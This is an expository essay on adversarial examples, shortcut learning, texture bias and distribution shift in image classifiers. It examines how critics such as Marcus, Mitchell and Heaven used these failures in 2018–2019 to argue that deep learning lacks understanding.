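# Adversarial Examples, Shortcut Learning and Texture Bias as Evidence That AI Does Not Understand

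## Four ways an image classifier can fail, and what critics mean by understanding

Adversarial examples, shortcut learning and texture bias are names for odd behaviour that researchers found in image-recognition programs during the 2010s, when those programs were beginning to match people on standard tests of object recognition. Late in the decade, critics of deep learning (the method behind the programs) cited this behaviour as evidence that the programs understood nothing of what they labelled. They often also cited a related problem, lower accuracy on ordinary photographs from a new source. Whether their conclusion follows depends on which failure they have in mind and what they mean by "understand".

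### How a classifier learns, and what its test score leaves open

An image classifier is a program that assigns one label from a fixed list to a picture. The classifiers in this debate are neural networks. The network takes in a picture as a grid of numbers, with separate brightness values for red, green and blue at each pixel. Layers of arithmetic turn these numbers into one score per label, and the network outputs the label with the highest score. The arithmetic uses adjustable numbers called parameters. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind most of this research, has 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) charts some of the best-known networks that competed on ImageNet, and each of them has more parameters than there were training pictures.

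People train the network on pictures with the correct labels attached (the training set) rather than programming in a definition of a cow. The parameters start out random. A formula called the loss gives a high number whenever the correct label scores badly, and the training procedure adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many passes, the network labels nearly all the training pictures correctly. A lookup table could do that too, so developers hold back a random part of the collection, the test set, and count how often the network labels those unfamiliar pictures correctly.

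Testing a network on held-out pictures can reveal that it has merely memorised its training pictures. It cannot show which rule the network has learned, because any regularity in the training pictures also appears in the test pictures. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In every training picture the star was at the top right or bottom left, and the moon at the top left or bottom right. The network could solve the task by at least three rules, using shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) or position. All three give the same answers on a test set with the same layout. When the researchers put stars and moons in new positions, the network dropped to random guessing, which showed that it had learned to go by position.

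Even models trained on the same data can learn different rules. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the starting parameters. The models scored the same on the ordinary test but differently on "stress tests", inputs that probe one particular behaviour. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) explains more generally that the loss uses only data from the training source, so it does not determine how a model performs on data from elsewhere.

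### One cow classifier, four failures

Imagine a classifier with four labels: cow, camel, seal and elephant. Its makers bought all their photographs from one picture agency, where cows stand on grass, camels on sand, seals on ice and elephants on dry earth. It gets 96 percent of the test set right. (All of this is invented, the 96 percent included.)

An adversarial example is an input altered by calculation, usually too slightly for people to notice or care, so that a particular model gets it wrong. For example, someone can take a cow photograph that the classifier gets right and work out, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it slightly would lower the "cow" score more. Making all these changes at once can produce a picture that looks the same as before but that the classifier labels "seal". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported the effect in deep networks in *Intriguing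 properties of neural networks*.

The formal definition is short. Write $h$ for the classifier, $x$ for the original picture, $y$ for its correct label and $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) for a limit on the size of the change. An altered picture $x'$ is an adversarial example if

$$h(x) = y, \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon, \qquad h(x') \ne y.$$

*Get Global Guarantees* (2025) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that the classifier gets wrong, where the classifier gets the original right and the alteration stays within a set limit. The size of the alteration can be measured in different ways, and a common choice is the largest change to any single brightness value. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) ran attacks with the limit set at $\varepsilon = 2/255$, so no value could move by more than two of the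 255 steps between black and full brightness.

The definition takes for granted that $y$ is still the right label for $x'$. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) lists three versions in common use. The first requires only that the classifier's answer change, the second that it differ from the true label of the original picture, and the third that it differ from the true label of the altered picture. The third is surely what everybody wants, but usually nobody has labelled the altered picture. The size limit works around this, because a change too small to see leaves the true label the same. *Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) acknowledges that a limit on pixel changes stands in for "visually indistinguishable", which is hard to define rigorously, and that such distances measure perceived similarity badly. If a photograph is shifted one pixel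 to the left, no viewer will notice, yet many of its values will change by far more than $\varepsilon$.

An attack also measures something other than the usual test score. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over typical pictures, $\mathbb{E}[L(\theta, x, y)]$, where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside the average:

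$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big].$$

For each picture, the attacker picks the most damaging change $\delta$ within the limit, and the results are then averaged. The corresponding error rate, called the worst-case error, can be very high even when a model's ordinary error is very low.

The effect does not require training. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, studied convolutional networks, long the standard type for pictures, with two possible answers and random parameters, which means the networks had learned nothing. They proved that, under some conditions on the layers, one calculated step flips the answer with a probability of at least 95 percent. For typical inputs, the length of that step is on the order of the picture's length (as a list of numbers) divided by $\sqrt{d}$,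 where $d$ is the number of values in the picture. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the divisor is about 388.

The next failure needs no calculation and can happen with ordinary photos. A classifier may label a holiday photo of a cow on a beach "camel" because it relies on the ground as much as on the animal. Grass is a spurious cue, a feature that goes along with "cow" in the data without being part of what "cow" means. A rule that relies on such a cue is a shortcut. It works on the training data and on similar test data, but fails when the cue and the label no longer go together. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) reports a real case. A commercial recognition service gave "cow" a confidence of 0.99 for a cow in an alpine pasture. For a cow by the sea, its top five labels included water and beach but not cow.

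Whether a feature is spurious depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a program that sorts birds into landbirds and waterbirds. The background is spurious if users want the birds sorted by their own characteristics, but if users want them sorted by habitat, the background is relevant and the birds' characteristics are spurious.

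The third failure is texture bias, the tendency to label a picture by its surface pattern rather than by the object's shape when the two disagree. If the outline of a cow is filled with elephant hide, people call it a cow, but the classifier labels it an elephant. Such a test picture is called a cue-conflict image. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made these images with style transfer, software that repaints one picture in the surface pattern of another. They define a texture as a region whose statistics are the same all over, so a picture packed with bottles counts as a texture but a single bottle does not. They define shape as the contours that describe an object's three-dimensional form, which is more than its silhouette.

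The picture has no correct label, so "elephant" is not, strictly speaking, an error. The experimenters told human participants that "there is no right or wrong answer" and recorded whether each choice, by person or network, matched the shape or the texture.

Finally, the makers of the cow classifier ask farmers, zookeepers and tourists for new photographs of the same four animals. Nobody has tampered with these pictures, and most of the cows stand on grass, but accuracy still falls from 96 percent to 87. The drop may have no single cause. One cow is half behind a gate, and another was photographed at dusk. This is a natural distribution shift, a difference between training and test pictures that arises from how people collected them. If the makers had instead added blur or artificial snow to the old pictures, the shift would be synthetic.

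A lower score on new pictures might only mean that the new pictures are worse or their labels sloppier. Taori and colleagues therefore used natural test sets that people had thoroughly checked for correct labels, and compared them with old pictures from matching categories. They also cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on the original ImageNet test set and on a later replication of it. (They go on to ask whether a model does better on shifted data than its ordinary accuracy would predict, which they call effective robustness.)

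The four tests differ in their design as follows.

| Failure | Who or what chooses the input | What stays fixed | What researchers measure | Are people the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | An algorithm, usually aimed at one model | The original picture, up to a change of size $\varepsilon$, and its label | Worst-case error within the limit | Only as the source of correct labels |
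| Shortcut | Someone who finds or makes pictures in which a suspected cue is missing or misleading | The kind of object and its label | Loss of accuracy when the cue no longer helps | They decide which cues belong to the task |
| Texture bias | An experimenter who merges two pictures | The shape of one object and the texture of another | How often answers follow shape and how often texture | Yes, they judge the same pictures |
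| Natural distribution shift | Whoever collects the new photographs, usually with no model in view | A compatible list of labels, on unmodified pictures | Accuracy on the new set against the old | As a check that the new set is fair |

Discussions of adversarial examples most often get the last column wrong. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) points out that an adversarial example is defined by a mistake, not by a difference from human judgment. Otherwise, adversarial examples for people would be impossible by definition. Human judgment still matters because it often determines the labels. *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples* (2016) calls the source of the true labels an "oracle", and for pictures the oracle is often a group of human annotators.

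The categories overlap. A texture can be a shortcut, and Geirhos and colleagues use a cat with elephant skin as one of the main illustrations in their 2020 paper on shortcuts. A shift can expose a shortcut, as in the beach cow example, where the agency's cow pictures included no beaches. Geirhos and colleagues also describe adversarial attacks as tests on worst-case data for one specific model, and suspect that shortcut learning explains at least part of their success. Taori and colleagues classify adversarial examples and restyled pictures as synthetic distribution shift. They also include a collection called ImageNet-A, which falls between two rows of the table because its photographs are unmodified, but its makers kept only those that a particular network had misclassified.

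### Three claims inside "it does not understand"

Someone who concludes from the cow classifier's record that it "does not understand" may be making any of three claims, and some could be true even if others are false.

Critics may mean that the system works differently from people. Geirhos and colleagues drew a conclusion of this kind from their cue-conflict images in 2018, writing of "fundamentally different classification strategies". *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) argues from adversarial examples that networks and the human visual system process their input in substantially different ways. *Can you hear me now?* (2020) explains that such a difference matters to psychologists because it threatens the hope of using networks as models of human perception. This claim leaves open whether networks or people do better.

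Critics may also mean that the system lacks any representation of what makes a cow a cow. Beery and colleagues suggested that the algorithms of 2018 mostly matched patterns by rote, when they should have abstracted "visual concepts" that carry over to new situations. Mądry and colleagues made the weaker claim that adversarial examples show models "are not learning the underlying concepts in a robust manner". This claim is weaker because it allows that models may have the concepts in a fragile form.

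This claim is about something inside the system, and test results are only indirect evidence for it. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is how that capacity is exercised on one occasion under particular constraints. A farmer who misses a cow in the fog still has the concept of a cow. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies the distinction to machines and warns against both reading human traits into output too easily and dismissing a capacity because it does not take a recognisably human form. Concluding that a system has no concept of a cow because it works differently from us risks the second error.

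The remaining claim is the practical one that nobody should rely on the system. D'Amour and colleagues call a model credible when people can trust it in practice, and they link that trust to whether the model has learned the structure its task requires. In 2020 Taori and colleagues wrote that reliable classification under distribution shift had still not been achieved. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a 2025 guide from the US standards institute NIST, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues described defence against adversarial examples as a well-known challenge that needs more research.

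Whether a classifier can be relied on depends on how it is used, though. Someone who counts cattle along a coast has to worry about errors caused by sand in the background, but can probably ignore noise computed to fool the classifier. A company that filters forbidden pictures may need to worry more about computed noise than about backgrounds, because some of its users have a reason to attack the filter.

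## How critics and reporters used these failures, 2018 and 2019

Four texts from these two years treat strange mistakes as evidence of a general weakness in deep learning. *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), by the psychologist Gary Marcus, lists ten objections to the method. *Artificial Intelligence Hits the Barrier of Meaning* (2019), by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, is an opinion piece that the *New York Times* printed in November 2018 and a journal reprinted with references. Marcus also wrote a book, *Rebooting AI* (2019), with the computer scientist Ernest Davis. In October 2019, *Nature* ran a feature by the science writer Douglas Heaven, *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*.

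Critics and reporters took examples from speech, translation and video games as well as from pictures. Some of these examples fit none of the four kinds of failure and are best called ordinary errors, which every system that scores below 100 percent makes. An ordinary error is a wrong answer on an input that nobody altered, where nobody has run a test that would show the cause.

| Exhibit | Who uses it | Kind |
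|---|---|---|
| A 3D-printed turtle that a classifier labels "rifle" | Marcus; Marcus and Davis | Adversarial example |
| A stop sign with stickers that a classifier reads as another sign | Marcus; Mitchell; Marcus and Davis; Heaven | Adversarial example |
| A baseball labelled "espresso"; a banana with a sticker labelled "toaster" | Marcus and Davis | Adversarial example |
| Sound that people hear as music and a voice assistant treats as a command | Mitchell | Adversarial example, in audio |
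| Altered screen pixels that make a game-playing program lose | Marcus; Heaven | Adversarial example, in games |
| Stripes labelled "school bus"; wavy lines labelled "penguin" | Marcus (stripes); Heaven (lines) | Close to adversarial examples, but with no original picture |
| A simulated goalkeeper that falls down and so confuses the striker | Heaven | An attack, but the change is large and visible |
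| An irrelevant sentence that misleads a reading program | Marcus; Mitchell | Shortcut, exposed on purpose |
| The game Breakout with the paddle moved | Marcus; Mitchell | Shortcut, exposed by a synthetic shift |
| Familiar objects in odd positions, such as an overturned school bus | Marcus and Davis; Heaven | Distribution shift, partly synthetic and partly natural |
| An elephant pasted into a living room; odd lighting and image filters | Mitchell | Synthetic distribution shift |
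| An unaltered photograph of a mushroom labelled "pretzel" | Heaven | Natural photographs, chosen for their difficulty |
| A parking sign captioned as a refrigerator; sand dunes confused with nudes | Marcus | Ordinary error |
| "Bareheaded" transcribed as "bear headed"; a pig put in a writing pen | Mitchell | Ordinary error |

The table does not include texture bias. Heaven mentions texture only in passing. The subject entered public discussion mainly through news reports on the cue-conflict experiment.

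### Exhibits that are hard to place

In section 3.9, on why people often cannot fully trust deep learning's answers, Marcus describes an otherwise impressive captioning program that called a parking sign covered in stickers a well-stocked refrigerator. He lists this mistake beside the striped "school buses" and just before the stop signs and the turtle, although nobody set out to cause it. The program may have used a shortcut, since many small bright things on a flat panel look a little like groceries on shelves. Testing this would require varying the stickers and the sign separately, and Marcus cites no such test. His sand dune example comes from a news story about a British police system that had trouble telling dunes from nudes, and he gives no test of the cause there either.

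Later in the paper he remarks that no healthy person would take a turtle for a rifle or a parking sign for a refrigerator. He is surely right, but the first mistake was the result of an attack and the second was an ordinary error. His remark would be true even if all they had in common was that people don't make them.

Mitchell starts with two ordinary language errors. Her phone turned "The bareheaded man needed a hat" into a sentence about a bear-headed man, and Google Translate translated a pig's "pen" into French as "stylo", which means a writing pen. These may be the best examples for her purpose in any of the four texts, because choosing the right meaning of "pen" seems to require some knowledge of pigs. But each is a single sentence, and they don't show how often the programs got such things right.

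The irrelevant sentence comes from a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, which both Marcus and Mitchell cite. They used SQuAD, a test in which a program must mark the words in a passage that answer a question. One passage about the Super Bowl mentioned that John Elway had won Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, the program correctly picked Elway. Jia and Liang then added a sentence at the end about a quarterback called Jeff Dean (the name of a well-known Google engineer), who had jersey number 37 in Champ Bowl XXXIV. The program now answered "Jeff Dean". Marcus reports that such additions cut the mean accuracy of sixteen models from 75 percent to 36 percent.

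Jia and Liang built these inputs to cause errors and called them adversarial examples. But the added sentence is in plain sight, so the limit $\varepsilon$ on the size of a change does not apply. The right answer stays the same because the new sentence is about a different game. The sentence also closely echoes the question, with a quarterback, a bowl game, and two numbers that are each off by one. A program that looked for the stretch of text most like the question would make this mistake, which is a reason to count it as a shortcut. This is the only example for which Marcus gives a before-and-after score; he gives no rates for the examples in section 3.9.

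Breakout is an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had trained a program to play it, and the commentary on a widely shared video said that after 240 minutes of training the program realised that digging a tunnel through the wall was the best technique. Marcus objected that the program had not learned this, because it did not know what a tunnel or a wall was. As evidence he cited a 2017 study by Ken Kansky and colleagues at the company Vicarious, who tested a newer DeepMind technique on slightly altered versions of the game. The newer technique failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a wall in the middle of the screen. In ordinary Breakout the paddle is always at the same height, so a program can learn to depend on that without lowering its score.

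This is good evidence against the commentary, because a player who had worked out the point of tunnelling should cope with a slightly higher paddle. It is weaker evidence about the wall, since the program may have failed only because it could no longer keep track of the paddle. Marcus took the failure as a reason not to credit the program with a concept of a tunnel or a wall, which is a claim about representation. His next sentence, on distractors, makes the more modest claim that the patterns deep learning extracts are "more superficial than they initially appear".

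### One cause: inputs unlike the training data

Marcus connects these failures through an experiment he did in 1997. He trained small neural networks to take a binary number as input and return the same number. During training he showed them only even numbers, whose last binary digit is 0. Afterwards they could copy even numbers they had never seen, such as 6 and 14, but when he gave them 15 (1111 in binary), they returned 14 (1110). A person who saw the training examples would conclude that the task was to copy. The networks had never seen an output that ended in 1, and they kept producing 0 as the last digit.

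Marcus calls the region around the training examples the training space. In his terms, networks can interpolate within it (fill in cases between the ones they have seen) but cannot extrapolate beyond it. In section 3.11 of the 2018 paper he suggests that people can see many of the problems he has reviewed, "the vulnerability to fooling" among them, as extensions of this one. As premises and conclusions, the argument runs:

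1. Networks do well on inputs close to their training examples and start to break down further out.
2. The inputs that fool networks lie further out.
3. So the vulnerability to fooling is an extension of the failure to generalise beyond the training examples. (From 1 and 2.)
4. Deep learning has no general solution to that failure.
5. So artificial general intelligence will need other tools as well. (From 3 and 4.)

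The second premise fits some cases much better than others. It fits the raised paddle, which never occurred in training. Nobody knows whether it fits the parking sign. It is an odd fit for an adversarial example, because the altered picture may differ from the original by at most two brightness steps per value, and the original may itself be a training picture. The altered picture would then be very close to the training data when measured in pixels. It may be far away by some other measure, but Marcus does not supply one.

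In a footnote, Marcus also recalls a network from the 1980s that produced bizarre past tenses, such as "membled" for "mail" and "toureder" for "tour". He presents these as the older counterpart of adversarial examples, although the network made these errors without an attacker.

*Why Robot Brains Need Symbols*, which Marcus wrote for the magazine *Nautilus* in December 2018, discusses a classifier that mistook an overturned school bus for a snowplough. The example came from Michael Alcorn and colleagues, who had found that classifiers often failed on familiar objects in unusual positions. Marcus called it "a revealing mistake". In his view, it showed that the program could not distinguish features that often appear with an object, such as the snow around a snowplough, from features the object should have, such as the plough itself.

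That explanation attributes the error to a shortcut. Marcus then says that contrived objects had already produced similar examples, and he cites the baseball that a classifier labelled "espresso". A few paragraphs later, he endorses Alcorn and colleagues' explanation that networks can fail on inputs from outside the training distribution, and he equates it with his own finding from the 1990s. The two explanations are compatible for the bus, because an unusual picture would expose a reliance on snow. The shortcut explanation may not apply to the baseball, because its makers designed its surface to get the wrong label, so the mistake need not depend on anything that tends to appear with espresso in photographs.

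The essay also records a reply from Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, who likened the overturned objects to Picasso paintings. Marcus answered that some of the images were unedited photographs, which was a fair answer, since buses do tip over.

His older argument, which he also sets out in the essay, does not depend on any of these pictures. He argues that people can extend a universal rule, such as "copy the input", to any new case, but that networks of the kind he studied in 1998 cannot, because they cannot generalise outside their training space. He concludes that such networks do not explain this human ability. Elsewhere in the essay, he lists adversarial examples among the "strong suggestive evidence" that deep learning has limits, but concedes that nobody has formally proved such limits.

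*Rebooting AI* mostly adds examples to the argument rather than new steps. On pages 58 to 60, Marcus and Davis show the turtle, the baseball, a piggy bank that a classifier labelled "tiger cat" after researchers added a patch of visible noise, the banana with its toaster sticker and the stop sign. The overturned bus comes next, and nothing in the sequence of images marks that this picture, unlike the attacks before it, needed no computed pattern. On page 58 they also discuss a photograph of two smiling women on their phones, from a study of captioning programs that mention objects not in the picture. According to the publisher's description, Marcus and Davis conclude that AI we can trust requires common sense and deep understanding, and that statistical analysis of ever larger data collections will not be enough. Their inference is roughly that programs make mistakes no person with common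 sense would make, so they lack common sense, and so we cannot trust them until someone builds it in.

Marcus soon named this pattern in *The Next Decade in AI* (Marcus, 2020), calling intelligence "pointillistic" if it works in many cases but fails unpredictably in others that seem quite similar. His examples are the overturned bus and the Super Bowl passage. The term describes the results without specifying their cause, so it can apply to failures from either distribution shift or shortcuts. He also wrote that a system with what he and Davis call deep understanding could look at any scenario and answer the questions a journalist would ask: who, what, where, why, when and how.

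### A missing grasp of meaning

Mitchell took her title from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered whether AI would ever crash "the barrier of meaning". She uses "understanding" to mean the ability to grasp the meaning of the situations we experience. Her list has two parts. The first contains the two language errors, the misleading snippets of text, the odd lighting and filters, noise added to pictures of faces, the elephant, and the altered games. She says programs become unreliable in these cases because the situation differs, even if only slightly, from what they were trained on. That explanation fits the filters and the games, but it is less clear what was unfamiliar in the example of the man without a hat.

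The second part begins with the words "Even more worrisome" and covers adversarial examples. Her examples are tiny changes to images, the stop sign, and audio that sounds like background music but gives a voice assistant a hidden command. She considers these worse because a malevolent hacker can cause the errors with changes that people can't perceive or would think irrelevant. This distinction, based on the degree of danger, is hard to maintain, even in her own references. She lists the noisy faces in the first part, but the study she cites for them has "adversarial attacks" in its title, and Jia and Liang's paper has "adversarial examples" in its title.

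She then gives both parts the same explanation:

1. AI programs make errors that people would not make, on inputs only slightly different from their training data.
2. Attackers can cause further errors by changes that people don't notice or would ignore.
3. The programs do not understand their inputs or outputs in any humanlike way.
4. This lack makes them susceptible both to the unexpected errors and to the attacks.
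5. So larger networks and more data are unlikely to be enough, and AI researchers should go back to studying how people understand the world.

Mitchell supports the third premise with the failures and with the claim that anyone who works with AI systems knows it to be true. She says the failures "underscore" the lack of understanding, and she also uses the lack of understanding to explain the failures. This is legitimate reasoning, and doctors do the same when they infer a disease from its symptoms, but it works only if no other explanation fits a symptom better. For at least one failure on her list, another explanation had already been published.

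The item is the elephant. In September 2018, two months before her piece, Quanta Magazine's *Machine Learning Confronts the Elephant in the Room* reported on the study, in which researchers pasted an elephant into a living-room scene and an object-detection program began to mislabel or miss other things in the room. John Tsotsos, one of the researchers, had a fairly specific explanation. Information in such a program flows in one direction only, from pixels to final answer, and by the top layers every feature can interfere with every output. People who see something confusing go back for a second look, and the program could not. This is a point about how the network is wired. One could call the second look a part of understanding, but it suggests a different repair from the one Mitchell had in mind, and a different one again from Marcus's. (Marcus is in the article too. He called the study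 a reminder that deep learning "isn't really that deep".)

The reporter for Quanta Magazine also described the elephant study as having "the same spirit" as adversarial attacks, and mentioned the turtle and the toaster sticker. The article ends with a Google contest for classifiers that can withstand adversarial attacks, which it presents as a modest but necessary first step. Someone who had read only this article could easily conclude that a defence against computed attacks would also prevent the failures in the elephant study, though nothing Tsotsos said implies this.

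In her list, Mitchell writes that stickers can make a self-driving car's vision system mistake a stop sign for a yield sign, which seems to be a slip. Marcus in 2018, Marcus and Davis in the caption to their picture, and Heaven all say the same research involved a speed limit sign, and Heaven gives the label as "speed limit 45". Mitchell's argument doesn't depend on which sign it was, though mistaking a stop sign for a yield sign would be slightly less dangerous because the car would still slow down and check for traffic.

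### From patches of colour to tiny changes

Heaven opens with a car that speeds through a stop sign because of four small rectangles stuck on it, and immediately says that no such accident has happened. His feature has the widest range of examples of the four texts, and he usually says how each one came about. For example, he makes clear that the misread photograph of a mushroom was unaltered. But he doesn't keep the different kinds of example separate when he explains why networks fail.

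He writes that networks are powerful because they can pick up patterns in many features of an input. A network trained to recognise aircraft might find that patches of colour, texture or background predict the label as well as wings do. He says that, for the same reason, "a very small change" to the input can push the network into a different answer. His argument covers both which features a network uses, the issue in shortcuts and texture bias, and how large a change is needed to flip its answer, the issue in adversarial examples.

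A model can rely on shortcuts without being vulnerable to small changes. Suppose a crude program calls a picture "cow" whenever its average green value is above some threshold. It relies entirely on the grass, so it will miss a cow on a beach. But an attacker who can move each value by at most two steps can move the average by at most two steps, which changes the answer only for pictures already very close to the threshold. Conversely, a network that avoids shortcuts and relies only on wings could still be easy to attack, if a small computed change could disrupt whatever it uses to detect wings.

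The second half of Heaven's passage follows from the first only if the patterns a network picks up are the kind that tiny changes can reverse. That may well be true of many networks. If so, the fragility of the patterns would explain the attacks, whether the patterns belonged to the background or to the aircraft.

The same gap appears in the diagnosis that Heaven reports from Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of deep learning. Bengio says the root of the problem is that networks lack a good model for picking out what matters. A person still sees a lion in a doctored picture that a network takes for a library, because people have a mental model built on high-level features such as ears, a tail and a mane, and can disregard "low-level arbitrary or incidental details". He says we know which features matter from "a deep understanding of the structure of the world".

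Bengio's explanation would suit a classifier that recognised a lion by the savannah behind it. It suits the doctored picture less well, because the savannah, the mane, the colour of the fur and every other incidental detail that a person could name are unchanged. The explanation sounds equally good in both cases because "low-level" can describe either a visible background or pixel changes too faint to see. His explanation for failures on objects in strange positions is more definite. He says that most vision systems do not recognise that a beer can is a cylinder because they learn from flat images, and that learning in a three-dimensional environment would help.

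Put as an argument, the feature comes to this:

1. Networks use any feature that predicts the label, including incidental ones.
2. For that reason a very small change can tip them into a different answer.
3. People resist such changes because they understand the world well enough to know which features matter.
4. Networks have no such understanding.
5. So their brittleness is fundamental, and to get past it researchers will have to give them further abilities, such as exploring an environment or reasoning with rules.

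Like Mitchell, Heaven presents the lack of understanding as already known. Before describing the first adversarial examples, he writes that AI researchers "knew" that networks do not understand the world. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, supported the fifth step when he said that there were no fixes for the basic brittleness of deep networks.

In February 2019, Robert Geirhos, the first author of the cue-conflict study, linked texture and attacks even more directly in The Register's *Object-recognition AI*. He explained that networks learn the easiest associations they can, often between small texture-like pieces of a picture and a label. He added that adversarial examples were "clearly pointing to the same problem", that networks did not learn the "true" structure of the world. The reporter then asked whether the reliance on texture explains why small alterations fool networks.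 Geirhos and colleagues had retrained a network on pictures with misleading textures so that it relied more on shape, but it was still susceptible to adversarial examples. The reporter concluded, "So, no," and Geirhos agreed that a preference for shape was not a solution to them.

The two statements can both be true, because a network that has learned to use shape may still have missed much of the "true" structure of the world. But a description this broad fits almost any mistake, and it gave no guidance in practice, where one repair helped with one problem and left the other in place.

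The Register also reported that people were "accurate" on the cue-conflict images 95.9 percent of the time and networks between 17.2 and 42.9 percent. Those figures are the shares of choices that followed shape, so the article presented a difference in preference as poor accuracy by the networks. Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, published in July 2019, was more careful. It described the labels as leaning towards texture and noted that particular pixel changes could still fool the shape-trained networks. It also quoted Wieland Brendel, a co-author of the study, who warned against assuming that networks solve tasks the way people do: "we tend to forget there are other ways."

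Some of the confusion comes from the verb "fool". It implies that someone is playing a trick, which is true of the turtle. But Alcorn and colleagues used it in the title of their paper on strange poses, and Mitchell used it to describe how irrelevant text affects reading programs. When psychologists at the University of California, Los Angeles tested networks on shape and texture, Stuart Wolpert wrote in the university's news report that it was "easy to fool the networks", although the experiments compared how machines and people identify objects and needed no attacker. Describing every failure as being fooled makes it natural to look for a single weakness behind them all.

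### What a mixed list can support

Critics can still reasonably put different failures in one list. Someone deciding whether to let a program steer a car needs to know that stickers can change how it reads a sign and that it may not recognise a bus on its side, whether or not the two failures have a common cause. Separate causes are actually worse, because three unrelated faults that each spoil 1 percent of a program's answers make nearly 3 percent wrong and need three repairs, whereas a single fault behind the same errors would need only one. Marcus heads section 3.9 with a claim about trust, and his mixture of attacks and ordinary errors is reasonable evidence for it.

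The critics' examples are still limited evidence. They show that failures happen but, apart from Jia and Liang's result, give little idea of how often. That may be enough when the concern is attacks, because an attacker needs only one input that works. But someone buying a program for everyday use would mostly want to know how often it fails. The examples also don't show how a program compares with the people who would otherwise do the job, who make mistakes too.

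Mitchell ends her argument with a practical warning. She thinks the greatest danger of AI is that people will rely on it too heavily and let it act on its own without knowing its limits. In support she quotes the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, who wrote in his 2015 book *The Master Algorithm* that people fear a future takeover by very clever computers, whereas he thinks computers already run the world and the trouble is that they are "too stupid". The quotation helps her move from what programs lack to what people should do about them, but her warning doesn't depend on programs being stupid. A program is dangerous if people rely on it more than its record justifies, whatever goes on inside it. Domingos's remark is also older than most of the studies on her list, so it can't be a conclusion from them.

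None of the critics wanted to give up deep learning. Marcus compared it to a power screwdriver, useful alongside hammers and wrenches, and in his *Nautilus* essay he called it a terrific tool for recognising syllables and objects. The failures with the bus and the turtle were especially serious on that view, because deep learning was supposed to be best at recognising objects.

### How Marcus and Mitchell later changed the argument

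Marcus returned to the meaning of such examples in *What does it mean when an AI fails?* (Marcus, 2022), after the blogger Scott Alexander had pointed out that Marcus finds something a model can't do, a bigger model does it, and Marcus finds something else. Marcus accepted much of this. One of his standard test questions was where your clothes are if you dropped them off at the dry cleaner's and haven't picked them up. An early language model had said they were at "my mom's house", and a newer one answered correctly. Alexander had retried six prompts that the original GPT-3 got wrong, and a later version got four clearly right.

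Marcus replied that he had always cared about whether the general kind of failure kept turning up, not about single examples. He saw no reason to think that the underlying problem, "a lack of cognitive models of the world", had gone away. Davis rightly objected that Alexander had tried only the prompts that the old version failed, so he could not have noticed any on which the new version did worse. Marcus offered to bet that he and Davis would find plenty of failures within a day of getting unrestricted access to the next model, GPT-4.

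In 2018 each example looked like evidence by itself, but by 2022 Marcus treats each as a sample from a larger class of mistakes that he expects to persist. The newer position is harder to overturn by fixing particular mistakes. It also requires a clear account of which mistakes belong to the class, but Marcus's list of categories (physical reasoning, social reasoning, keeping track of objects and so on) is about language models. In the reply he does not return to the turtle or the stop sign, or withdraw the suggestion that those errors have the same source as the result of his copying experiment.

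Mitchell had treated the link between understanding and attacks as an open question before her opinion piece appeared. In October 2018 she and two colleagues held a workshop at the Santa Fe Institute. In questions sent out in advance, they asked whether a lack of understanding makes AI systems susceptible to adversarial examples, and whether anyone could defend systems against such attacks without giving them humanlike understanding. A month later, in the opinion piece, Mitchell answered the first question with a plain yes. She is more cautious in her report on the workshop, *On Crashing the Barrier of Meaning in AI* (Mitchell, 2020), where she writes that the lack of understanding "may underlie" the limits of AI systems and calls understanding ill-defined. The participants had agreed with the intuition that machines lacked understanding, but instead of defining it, they listed things that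 go with it in people and animals, such as causal models and the ability to form abstractions.

In 2021 she co-wrote a technical paper whose title, according to her publication list, begins "Adversarial perturbations are not so weird". The rest of the title refers to the kinds of features that classifiers learn, not to understanding.

By 2025 Mitchell was separating issues that her 2018 list had grouped together. In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines* (Mitchell, 2025), based on a keynote at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, she treats shortcuts, robustness to variations, generalisation to other tests, and the mechanism behind an answer as separate matters to check. She also wants researchers to run control experiments for rival explanations, as psychologists do with babies and animals. Her example is Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic until a psychologist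 showed that it failed whenever it could not see the questioner's face.

An experiment from her own group applies this to reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. The models and a group of people solved puzzles that required inferring a rule from a few examples of coloured grids, and the researchers asked for both the solution and the rule. When the solution was right, the models gave the intended rule about 70 percent of the time and people about 90 percent, though the rule a person or model states may not be the one they used. The experiment comes much closer to testing understanding than showing a model a turtle or a parking sign does, because it checks whether a correct answer came from the right idea.

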